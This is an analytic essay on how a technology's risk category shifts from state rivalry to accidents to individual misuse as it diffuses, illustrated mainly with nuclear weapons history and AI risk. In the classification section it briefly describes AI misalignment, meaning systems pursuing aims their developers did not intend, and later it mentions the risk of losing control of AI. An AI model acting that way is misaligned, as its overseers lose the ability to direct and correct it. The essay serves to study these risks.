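# How the risk category of a technology changes as it spreads from states to individuals

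## How are technological risks classified, and what would change a classification?

Technological risk is the chance that an invention will do harm through its use, its failure or its effect on how people behave. Researchers who study the gravest cases, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI), usually sort them by cause, because knowing the cause helps identify whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Such a classification need not involve time, but according to what can be called the three-stage claim, the main danger from a technology changes as it spreads. At first only a few states have it, and the main danger is their rivalry. Later many laboratories have it, and the main danger is an accident. Eventually anyone can obtain it, and the main danger is that one of the few people who want to do great damage will use it.

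Nuclear weapons illustrate each of these dangers. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union produced some 70,000 warheads at its peak in 1986, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1954 an American test bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons where its designers had calculated 6, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The danger from individuals is still hypothetical. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever possessed nuclear weapons, so Bostrom imagines a world in which an ordinary person could build one. The example does not show the dangers arising in order, because Castle Bravo was a state's accident in the middle of the arms race.

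Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors over time. The empowered actors are all those who could carry out a given destructive act at a given moment. A capability's diffusion stage is the least-resourced kind of actor among them, such as a superpower, a well-equipped laboratory or a single person with a laptop. The bottleneck is the scarce input that keeps everyone else out, such as material, money, skill or organisation. For an atomic bomb, it is several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

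### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thought this division left too much out, so they added a structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Their scheme applies to technologies in general.

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a technology to do harm, as when a political saboteur circulates a faked video. Accident risk is the risk of harm from a technology or its operators behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. This definition also covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, even though the system may be performing very competently. Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives of many actors, for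 example by putting them under pressure to race. Changing one actor's behaviour would not prevent this kind of harm.

A harm can be classified by asking whether the risk would have been substantially lower if one person had behaved differently. If removing a malicious user's motive or access would have lowered it, the harm is classified as misuse. If a more careful or competent engineer would have lowered it, the harm is an accident. If the risk would have stayed much the same whichever single actor had behaved better, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the structural case to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

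Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one well-known reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, each side would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, and any war that followed might not involve an AI system.

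One event can fit more than one risk category. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The death was an accident if we consider only the last step, but the cause a step or two earlier was the incentives inside the company and in its market.

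This scheme already accounts for spread, though awkwardly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include in structural analysis the question of whether a technology produces "dual-use capabilities that could easily diffuse", where dual-use means serving both peaceful and harmful ends. Yet the harm from such diffusion would often be misuse. The result of the test also depends on the number of would-be attackers. Stopping a lone attacker removes most of the risk, but stopping one of thousands changes almost nothing, so by the letter of the test the risk has become structural even though every attack is malicious.

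### Bostrom's four types of vulnerability

Bostrom's classification covers a much narrower range of harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, most of them beneficial or mixed in their effects, and asks whether the urn holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual. He leaves open whether the hypothesis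 is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, the first condition means some 1.2 billion deaths. He distinguishes four ways such an event could happen.

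- In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have the ability to cause devastation and face incentives to use it.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.
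- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering it is devastation that nobody intended.

Type-1 risks differ from both forms of Type-2 in motive. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, so a Type-1 capability has to reach many people before it reaches someone who does. In Type-2, normal leaders can be tempted to strike first in a nuclear crisis, and normal consumers can be tempted by the savings from a polluting fuel.

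A technology can be harder to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability if each use does more damage. Bostrom gives the example of a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive even if there were many such teams, and the technology may not qualify as Type-1. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that can kill billions from a single release, the technology qualifies, because one success anywhere is enough. A hydrogen bomb that an average person could easily make would also qualify. One person could not end civilization with it, but hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city.

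This matters for the three-stage claim because the number of people with access doesn't by itself determine the type of a risk. A sufficiently destructive method could create a Type-1 vulnerability while only some thousands of specialists knew how to use it, long before "anyone" could.

### Three nuclear counterfactuals

To illustrate three of his four types Bostrom uses the same technology, and changes one or two facts about it each time. (Type-2b is the exception, with its altered climate.)

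Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment changes who can build a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom supposes that its energy could have been released by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have had to explain why, and each explanation would have spread the idea. Even if a government had banned nuclear physics, dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason. Other countries would have discovered the method independently. Confiscating batteries and banning glass might have become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but pieces of glass would have remained available for years. In Bostrom's better outcome, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance.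 In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

How far the real world is from this depends on the bottleneck. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, at more than 20 billion dollars in 2023 prices. Yet the energy in a one-kiloton explosion, bought as wholesale electricity, would cost on the order of 50,000 dollars. The project was expensive because fissile material is hard to make, and a physicist in 1933 could not have predicted the expense from a simple argument about energy.

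In "Safe first strike", large states still hold the weapons, but their incentives are different. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could be fairly sure of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines that submarines were easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wider radius, and that no one could detect a launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would then have survived relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted. This scenario is a Type-2a vulnerability, even though the actors and the explosive are the same as in the real Cold War.

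"Castle Bravissimo" is a counterfactual that changes what the builders know. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed more. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly indicated that it would not. In the counterfactual, the atmosphere can ignite, an error in the calculations is as easy to overlook as the one about lithium-7, and the first test in 1945 ends life on Earth.

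Bostrom doubts that the risk of the first nuclear test igniting the atmosphere is a clear case of Type-0. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Rivalry would then have driven the decision, which puts this version under Type-2a, though nobody would have intended the catastrophe. Bostrom therefore requires a Type-0 disaster to come from bad luck, meaning that the main actors would have chosen to proceed even if they had been well coordinated. His clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into a different form of matter.

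### Where the three-stage claim comes from

The nearest early statement of the claim is a passing remark by Bostrom in a discussion of whether changing people's motives would help. He notes that a dangerous new technology may at first be difficult to use and need special equipment, so for some years only people with bioscience expertise in a particular type of laboratory might be able to use it. Screening applicants for jobs in those laboratories could then noticeably reduce the risk, and the delay would leave time to prepare for wider diffusion. In this example a single technology spreads from a few people to many, but the risk is misuse throughout, because the worry in the laboratory is a malicious employee. There is no period of state rivalry or of accidents.

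In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, contrasted the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which needed rare materials or large-scale activities, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose "accidents and abuses" would be within reach of individuals. His comparison runs from states to individuals and includes accidents, but it compares different technologies in different centuries, so it isn't evidence of what happens to one technology as it ages. The astronomer Martin Rees, in an article that accompanied his book *Our Final Century?*, thought it conceivable that ordinary citizens could one day have the destructive power once held only by the leaders of the nuclear superpowers. He also doubted that the world could ever become that unstable, because attacks on the scale of the worst present-day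 terrorism would have disrupted society long before.

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, in *Power to the People* (2020), describes the spread of lethal means from the state to the public as an old trend that recent technology has made worse. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, she allows for exceptions by distinguishing open technological revolutions from closed ones, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access. The political scientist Daniel Deudney coined the word "omniviolence" for the end point of this trend. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* links it to a fall in the number of killers needed for a given number of victims.

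Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, also judge a capability by its stage, though only for misuse. They trace a path along which malicious actors first become aware of a capability, then find it practical to deploy, and finally keep using it because they benefit from it. They call this an access ratchet because wider access generally cannot be undone. They considered harm from Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, far less likely because no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product in the three years it had existed. Synthetic photographs of faces, by contrast, had been possible for well over a year when websites appeared that let anyone generate them without technical skill. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend asking where a capability is on the path, because both the risk and the suitable response depend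 on it.

None of these sources describes the whole sequence from state rivalry through laboratory accidents to individual misuse. The sequence is reconstructed here from their partial statements, which give the least support to the laboratory accident stage.

### How the stages fit the two schemes

Setting the stages beside the two classifications gives the following rough match.

| Stage of the claim | Category in Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Nearest type in Bostrom |
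|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between a few states | Structural risk | Type-2a |
| Accidents in many laboratories | Accident risk | None |
| Misuse by anyone | Misuse risk | Type-1 |
| No corresponding stage | Structural risk | Type-2b |

Type-0 also covers harm that nobody intended, so the gap in the second row is easy to miss. If a technician in one of several hundred laboratories let a known pathogen escape, the accident would not fit Type-0, because the danger was not hidden and devastation was not the default result of discovering the technology. Nearly all such escapes would also harm far less than 15 per cent of the world's population. If the laboratory had neglected its precautions to beat a competitor, a coordination failure would be part of the cause, and Bostrom's added condition excludes such failures. Type-0 does not suit the middle of the sequence in any case, because a hidden flaw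 of that kind appears when somebody first uses the technology, which is when the fewest actors have it.

Accidents remain a risk alongside misuse even when a technology has spread to individuals. *Error and Terror*, an essay comparing the two risks, imagines ten billion people, most of whom have access to some sort of doomsday button. Everyone with a button could press it by mistake, including the terrorists, so the people who might err far outnumber those who might attack. The number of possible accidents therefore grows along with the number of possible attacks. Error is not necessarily the greater danger, because a person who wants to press the button is much more likely to do so. Rees also allows for both risks when he writes that one person's irrationality or error could be enough.

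Wide diffusion can also bring structural risk back. One route is the Type-2b vulnerability in the fourth row of the table, which requires many actors but no malice. Another is the spread of technology among states. *Double or Nothing?* (2020), a University of Maryland working paper, considers technologies such as 3D printing and AI, which the private sector in the United States and allied countries has largely developed and which travel easily in digital form. If competitors' armed forces adopted them, the military balance could shift quickly and threaten stability between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a further route for AI. An AI system that is useless as a weapon may still help its owners do AI research. As such systems spread, more actors can work at the frontier, a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange, and the risks of misuse and of losing control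 of AI both rise.

Stages can also overlap. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) reports both an emerging arms race between major powers in autonomous weapons and the prospect that non-state groups will make such weapons from civilian drones and open-source software. This suggests that later stages add to earlier ones rather than replace them, and the claim is more plausible if it concerns only which stage contributes most to the risk.

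### Hazard, actors and label

When someone reports that a technology has moved from one category of risk to another, any of three things may have changed.

One factor is the hazard, meaning how much harm a given act would do. This depends on circumstances as well as the laws of physics. Nielsen points out that whether a particular molecule can start a pandemic depends on, among other things, how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. The hazard can therefore shrink even as more people gain access to the technology. Bostrom likewise describes vulnerabilities that disappear once protection against the damage becomes affordable.

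The set of actors able to cause harm can change while the hazard stays the same. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of engineered pandemics, considers a case in which all the necessary knowledge is already published but few people can act on it. Progress in AI might later enable bad actors to use that knowledge. Far more people could then make the pathogen, even though it would be no worse than before and no new scientific discovery would have occurred. In the paper's main model, the danger begins all at once after 15 years. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since the danger might well rise gradually. The three-stage claim similarly simplifies by drawing sharp lines between its stages.

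Finally, analysts can reclassify a risk even when neither the hazard nor the actors have changed. After the Uber crash, the explanation shifted from faulty vision to a disabled brake and then to company incentives. Nuclear weapons are a longer-running example. As Deudney recounts in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), the spread of nuclear capability was a secondary concern during the Cold War. From the mid-1980s, disarmament advocates began to stress that weapons might leak to radical groups, and the Soviet collapse and the attacks of September 2001 made this a leading concern. Since then, relations between Russia and the United States have worsened, arms control has broken down, and the danger of war between great powers has returned to prominence. The emphasis moved from states towards small groups and back, though no such group is known to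 have obtained a bomb.

Only a change in who a technology empowers is directly relevant to the three-stage claim. A technology's history supports the claim if actors with fewer resources became able to carry out the same destructive act, and the largest source of expected harm then shifted from rivalry to accident to misuse.

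## Why does the kind of risk depend on how many actors have a capability?

A disaster that any one actor is very unlikely to cause can still be likely if enough actors are able to cause it. Suppose each of N actors independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. While N × p is small, this is almost equal to N × p, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles the risk. Once N × p is well above 1, at least one disaster a year is nearly certain.

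The table applies the formula to three groups. The numbers are invented, except for the number of countries with nuclear weapons, which is nine (The Washington Post, 2025).

| Actors and act | Number of actors | Yearly chance for each | Expected events a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, deliberate attack | 9 | 1 in a million | 0.000009 | 0.0009% |
| Laboratories, accident | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
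| Individuals, successful attack | 10 million | 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 1% |

The one-in-a-billion figure for individuals assumes that one in a million capable people is willing to attack and tries once a year, and that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. With ten million capable people, there would be ten attempts a year and one success a century.

Every laboratory adds to the risk of accidents, but attacks require people who want to commit them, and such people are rare. If one actor in a million has that motive, a group of nine almost certainly includes none, while a group of ten million includes about ten. Misuse by individuals is therefore negligible at first but can become important as the technology spreads, even if the motive stays just as rare.

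However, the formula alone does not determine the order of the three stages. In the table, accidents are fifty times as frequent as successful attacks by individuals. Misuse would cause more expected harm only if a successful attack did more than fifty times as much damage as a typical accident. That is plausible for a weapon designed to kill, but it is an assumption about damage that does not follow from the number of actors.

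The risk depends as much on how likely each attempt is to succeed as on how many people try. If a better tool raised the success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, the same ten attempts a year would produce about one success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates an attacker's chance of success by multiplying the chances at each stage of the attack. With five stages and a 25 per cent chance at each, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Raising the chance to 50 per cent at every stage makes success about thirty times as likely, while raising it at only one stage doubles the overall chance. A tool that supplies information may therefore help less with a biological weapon, where some of the barriers are physical, than with a cyberattack.

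Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated risk by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI already increased the total risk in seven. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. They took most of their estimates from language models playing the part of experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

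### Rivalry between states

The figure of 0.0009 per cent for states would be badly misleading in a real crisis. It assumes each state's chance of attacking is fixed, but in a rivalry that chance depends on what the state expects its rival to do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other until two rational players attacked.

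He first tried a formula much like the one above that combined the probability that the rival wants to attack, the probability that the rival thinks we want to, the probability that the rival thinks we think he wants to, and so on. He gave it up because each probability was a separate guess, and nothing in the situation let him derive one from the previous one.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a game that avoids this difficulty. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side has a known probability P of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error. Striking first is worth (1 − P)h on average and waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph, so waiting is better when P is less than 1 − h.

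If h is 0.5, the limit for P is also 0.5. When P is 0.2 for each side, both wait, and the chance that at least one attacks is 36 per cent, which matches the formula for independent actors. When P is 0.6, that formula gives 84 per cent, but war is certain because each side does better by striking first. A larger first-strike advantage lowers the limit, so when h is 0.9, war is certain once P is just above 0.1. The risk in these cases ranges from 36 per cent to certainty, even though the number of actors is always two.

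More nuclear-armed states could even reduce the risk of nuclear war. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) showed that whether the total risk rises or falls depends on how much each state's probability of starting a nuclear war changes as the number of nuclear powers grows. If a tenth power made every state more than about 10 per cent less likely to attack, the total risk would fall. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf) describes a school of "optimists" who see virtually no risk that nuclear weapons will be used if more countries get them, and many of whom favour letting selected countries do so.

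Companies racing to build AI also respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews models in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe, and in which splitting an industry into more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when their private risk could reach 90 per cent. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how a company would behave, but this one suggests that p depends partly on competitors' behaviour.

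### Accidents caused by military competition

Rivalry can also make accidents more likely. Schelling considers a warning system that might mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. A state that becomes more afraid of attack can set the system to require less evidence, so that it misses fewer real attacks but responds to more false alarms. Its rival then has more reason to fear a mistaken attack and may adjust its own system in the same way, so either side becomes more likely to start a war by accident.

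In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank CNAS, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argues more broadly that the pursuit of military superiority will produce accidents, because armed forces pursue it by adopting technologies that are new, complex and opaque, and that interact with one another. Superiority may deter attacks, but it doesn't prevent malfunctions. Rivals then copy the technology, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and more countries' systems interact. Doubling the number of states from nine to eighteen raises the number of pairs from 36 to 153, so accidents that arise from interactions between states could grow much faster than the number of states.

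Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) describes some small-scale examples. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet and shot it down, killing both crew members. The army took the batteries off automatic operation, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched its battery back to automatic, and a US Navy pilot died. Testing can't remove the problem, because an enemy will try things the testers did not foresee.

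If Danzig is right, the first few states to have a technology should expect accidents like Castle Bravo, and competition will make them more frequent.

### The limits of deterrence

Deterrence means threatening an actor with a punishment that outweighs what it would gain by attacking. It works only if the defender can identify the attacker and the attacker cares about the punishment. States usually meet both conditions, since they have territory that others can strike and governments that want to survive, and with only nine nuclear powers, there would be few suspects after a nuclear attack.

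Ten million individuals are much harder to deter. Many of them could hope to stay anonymous, and a few would not mind being caught or killed. Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if every attacker were certain to be caught. He thinks it plausible, though he has no measurement, that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Two organised groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

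Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers would cut Type-1 risk (mass destruction by individuals or small groups) by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be. If it allowed an average person to kill at least a million people, he would consider it about equally likely that the true figure was one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten. Removing half of the willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

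Simple arithmetic reproduces his figures. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten. Halving the number of attackers therefore changes the outcome in about 10 per cent of cases if the uncertainty covers three factors of ten, and in 5 per cent if it covers six.

In the worked example, by contrast, halving the number of willing people would reduce successful attacks from one a century to one every two centuries. The results differ because the example uses a fixed success rate and counts single attacks, whereas Bostrom averages over technologies that nobody has invented yet. For some of those technologies, half the attackers would still be far more than enough. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps to reduce the number of attackers when a weapon is already known and hard to use.

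### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

More actors can mean more risk even when all of them are careful and mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want to serve the common good. Any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, a single member who overestimates it enough will cause the harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

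The same formula applies, with p as the chance that one member mistakes a harmful step for a good one. If the step's true value is −1 and members' errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is then about 50 per cent in a group of four and about 97 per cent in a group of twenty, even though a group this small would pose almost no risk of deliberate mass murder.

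Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge that decision. They are more confident in judging Thomas Austin, a grazier who introduced one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. This kind of harm comes from a deliberate act, but nobody intends it, so it is closer to accident risk than to misuse.

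The paper's remedy is for people to be more reluctant to act alone when more others could act. They might hold a vote, for instance, or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a member should act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two members, and 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse afflicts people who ignore the others' judgement, and that people who take that judgement into account can largely avoid the curse.

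A more serious objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, and that history does not clearly favour it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from the same record that unilateral action has been beneficial on the whole. That is a good reason not to discourage it everywhere, but it is less reassuring about an action that could cause a pandemic, since earlier successes would not compensate for one.

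### Sotos's model of civilizations' lifetimes

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) extends the calculation from one year to many, partly to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. He supposes that E actors can each end civilization, and that each has a yearly probability P of doing so. Civilization then survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P) years, where 0.7 approximates ln 2.

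Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilization, at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly probability of ending it must then be no more than 0.00035. To see how far biotechnology might raise E, he counted the people who published articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. If 180,000 people could end civilization, a median of 1,000 years would require a yearly probability of about one in 260 million for each of them. If each person's probability were one in ten million, the median would be about 39 years.

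The inputs behind these lifetimes are weak. Writing five articles on genetics does not give anyone the means to make and deliver a weapon that ends civilization, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people were engineering organisms. No technique for doing so is known, and in the model the first attempt always works. He also notes that better defences would reduce E. But holding P constant could make the model too optimistic, because someone might learn the technique in order to use it, and for that person P would be 1.

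Sotos's P includes hatred and mental illness as well as ineptitude and unsafe design. Because the model combines these causes, its results cannot show whether misuse or an accident would come first.

It is also unclear whether the number of people capable of great destruction has been rising. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more harm. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse and had found no strong trend either. On one index of lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons were about level with the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Hanson's objection, which predates the AI systems of the 2020s, is to the assumption that N grows, not to the formula itself.

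### When actors are not independent

The formula also assumes that one actor's disaster is independent of another's. Suppose that all 500 laboratories in the example bought the same faulty safety cabinet, and that the fault caused an accident either in every laboratory or in none. The chance of any accident in a year would be 0.1 per cent instead of 39 per cent, but any year with an accident would have 500. The expected number is half an accident a year either way. However the laboratories' risks are related, the chance of at least one accident must lie between 0.1 and 50 per cent. Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If four people rely on the same evidence and are therefore either all right or all wrong, the chance of a mistaken step is 16 per cent instead of 50.

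One disaster can also change the likelihood of others. Bostrom expects that once one individual had destroyed a city, the idea would occur to others everywhere, which would raise p. An accident might instead lower p by frightening other laboratories into taking more care.

When risks from different groups are independent, the chances of avoiding them multiply. The chance of a year without any of the events in the table is 0.999991 for states, 0.606 for laboratories and 0.990 for individuals, which multiply to 0.600. The chance of at least one event is therefore about 40 per cent, compared with 39 per cent before individuals gained the capability. A new group can only add to the total risk. It reduces the states' share of the expected events, but their own risk is still 0.0009 per cent and will fall only if those nine states become less likely to attack or fewer of them are able to.

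## Have nuclear weapons followed the path from states to individuals?

Nuclear weapons spread from one state in 1945 to nine by 2026, but as far as anyone knows, no individual or non-state group has ever had one. The United States had the only bombs for four years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel does not acknowledge its weapons, but most analysts think it had them by the late 1960s. India first tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

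### The superpower race and its accidents

For most of this period, governments feared a war between the United States and the Soviet Union more than any other nuclear danger. The two countries owned nearly all of the roughly 70,000 warheads that existed in 1986. By January 2026 the world total had fallen to 12,187, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual assessment from a Swedish peace research institute. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the United States and Russia still owned almost 86 per cent of them.

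The race also produced accidents. The worst in the American testing programme, Castle Bravo, happened when only three states had the bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on the reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The designers had discounted the lithium-7 in the fuel, but it broke up under fast neutrons and released tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The extra fusion raised the bomb's force from the predicted 6 megatons to 15, about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

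The weather made the error worse. *The Bravo Accident* cites an unexpected shift in the winds, but it also reports that by midnight, light and variable winds at low altitude had already raised the chance of fallout in the wrong place. The task force downgraded the outlook for Bikini to "unfavorable", ordered its own ships 50 miles further out, and went ahead with the test.

According to the Nuclear Museum, radioactive debris from the Castle Bravo test fell over 7,000 square miles. It exposed 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. *Its the 70th anniversary of the Castle Bravo nuclear test* (2024) recounts that on Rongelap, about 110 miles from the explosion, the fallout looked like snow and children played with it. The island became uninhabitable, and one of the fishermen died. The outcry added to the pressure for a test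 ban, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for less visible failures in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tests two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, an organisation can run a hazardous system almost without failure if it trains its staff well, learns from mistakes and installs back-ups. According to normal-accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways and which leaves little time to intervene. Sagan found a long series of close calls in the American military's records, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour high-reliability theory.

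One of them came on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

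The sabotage alarm was a safety device, so the episode supports Sagan's argument that back-ups can create new ways for a system to fail. A defender of high-reliability theory could answer that the safeguards worked, since someone stopped the aircraft in time. Either way, the wiring fault was dangerous mainly because it happened during the crisis, when the pilots had more reason to believe the alarm.

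A clean record also rules out only a very high risk of accidental explosion and can't show that the risk was small. NTI's *A Perfect Record* points out that it is hard to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, and that no warhead had exploded by accident in the first 70 years of the nuclear age. If the yearly chance of such an explosion had been a constant 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 70 years without one would still have been about 50 per cent (0.99^70). At a yearly chance of 4 per cent, it would have been nearly 6 per cent.

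### The Nth Country Experiment

During the arms race, American officials also worried about who would get the bomb next. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem" because they could not say how many more would follow. In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without any secret information. The laboratory wanted to learn how far secrecy could keep more countries from getting the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving documents, with many passages still blacked out.

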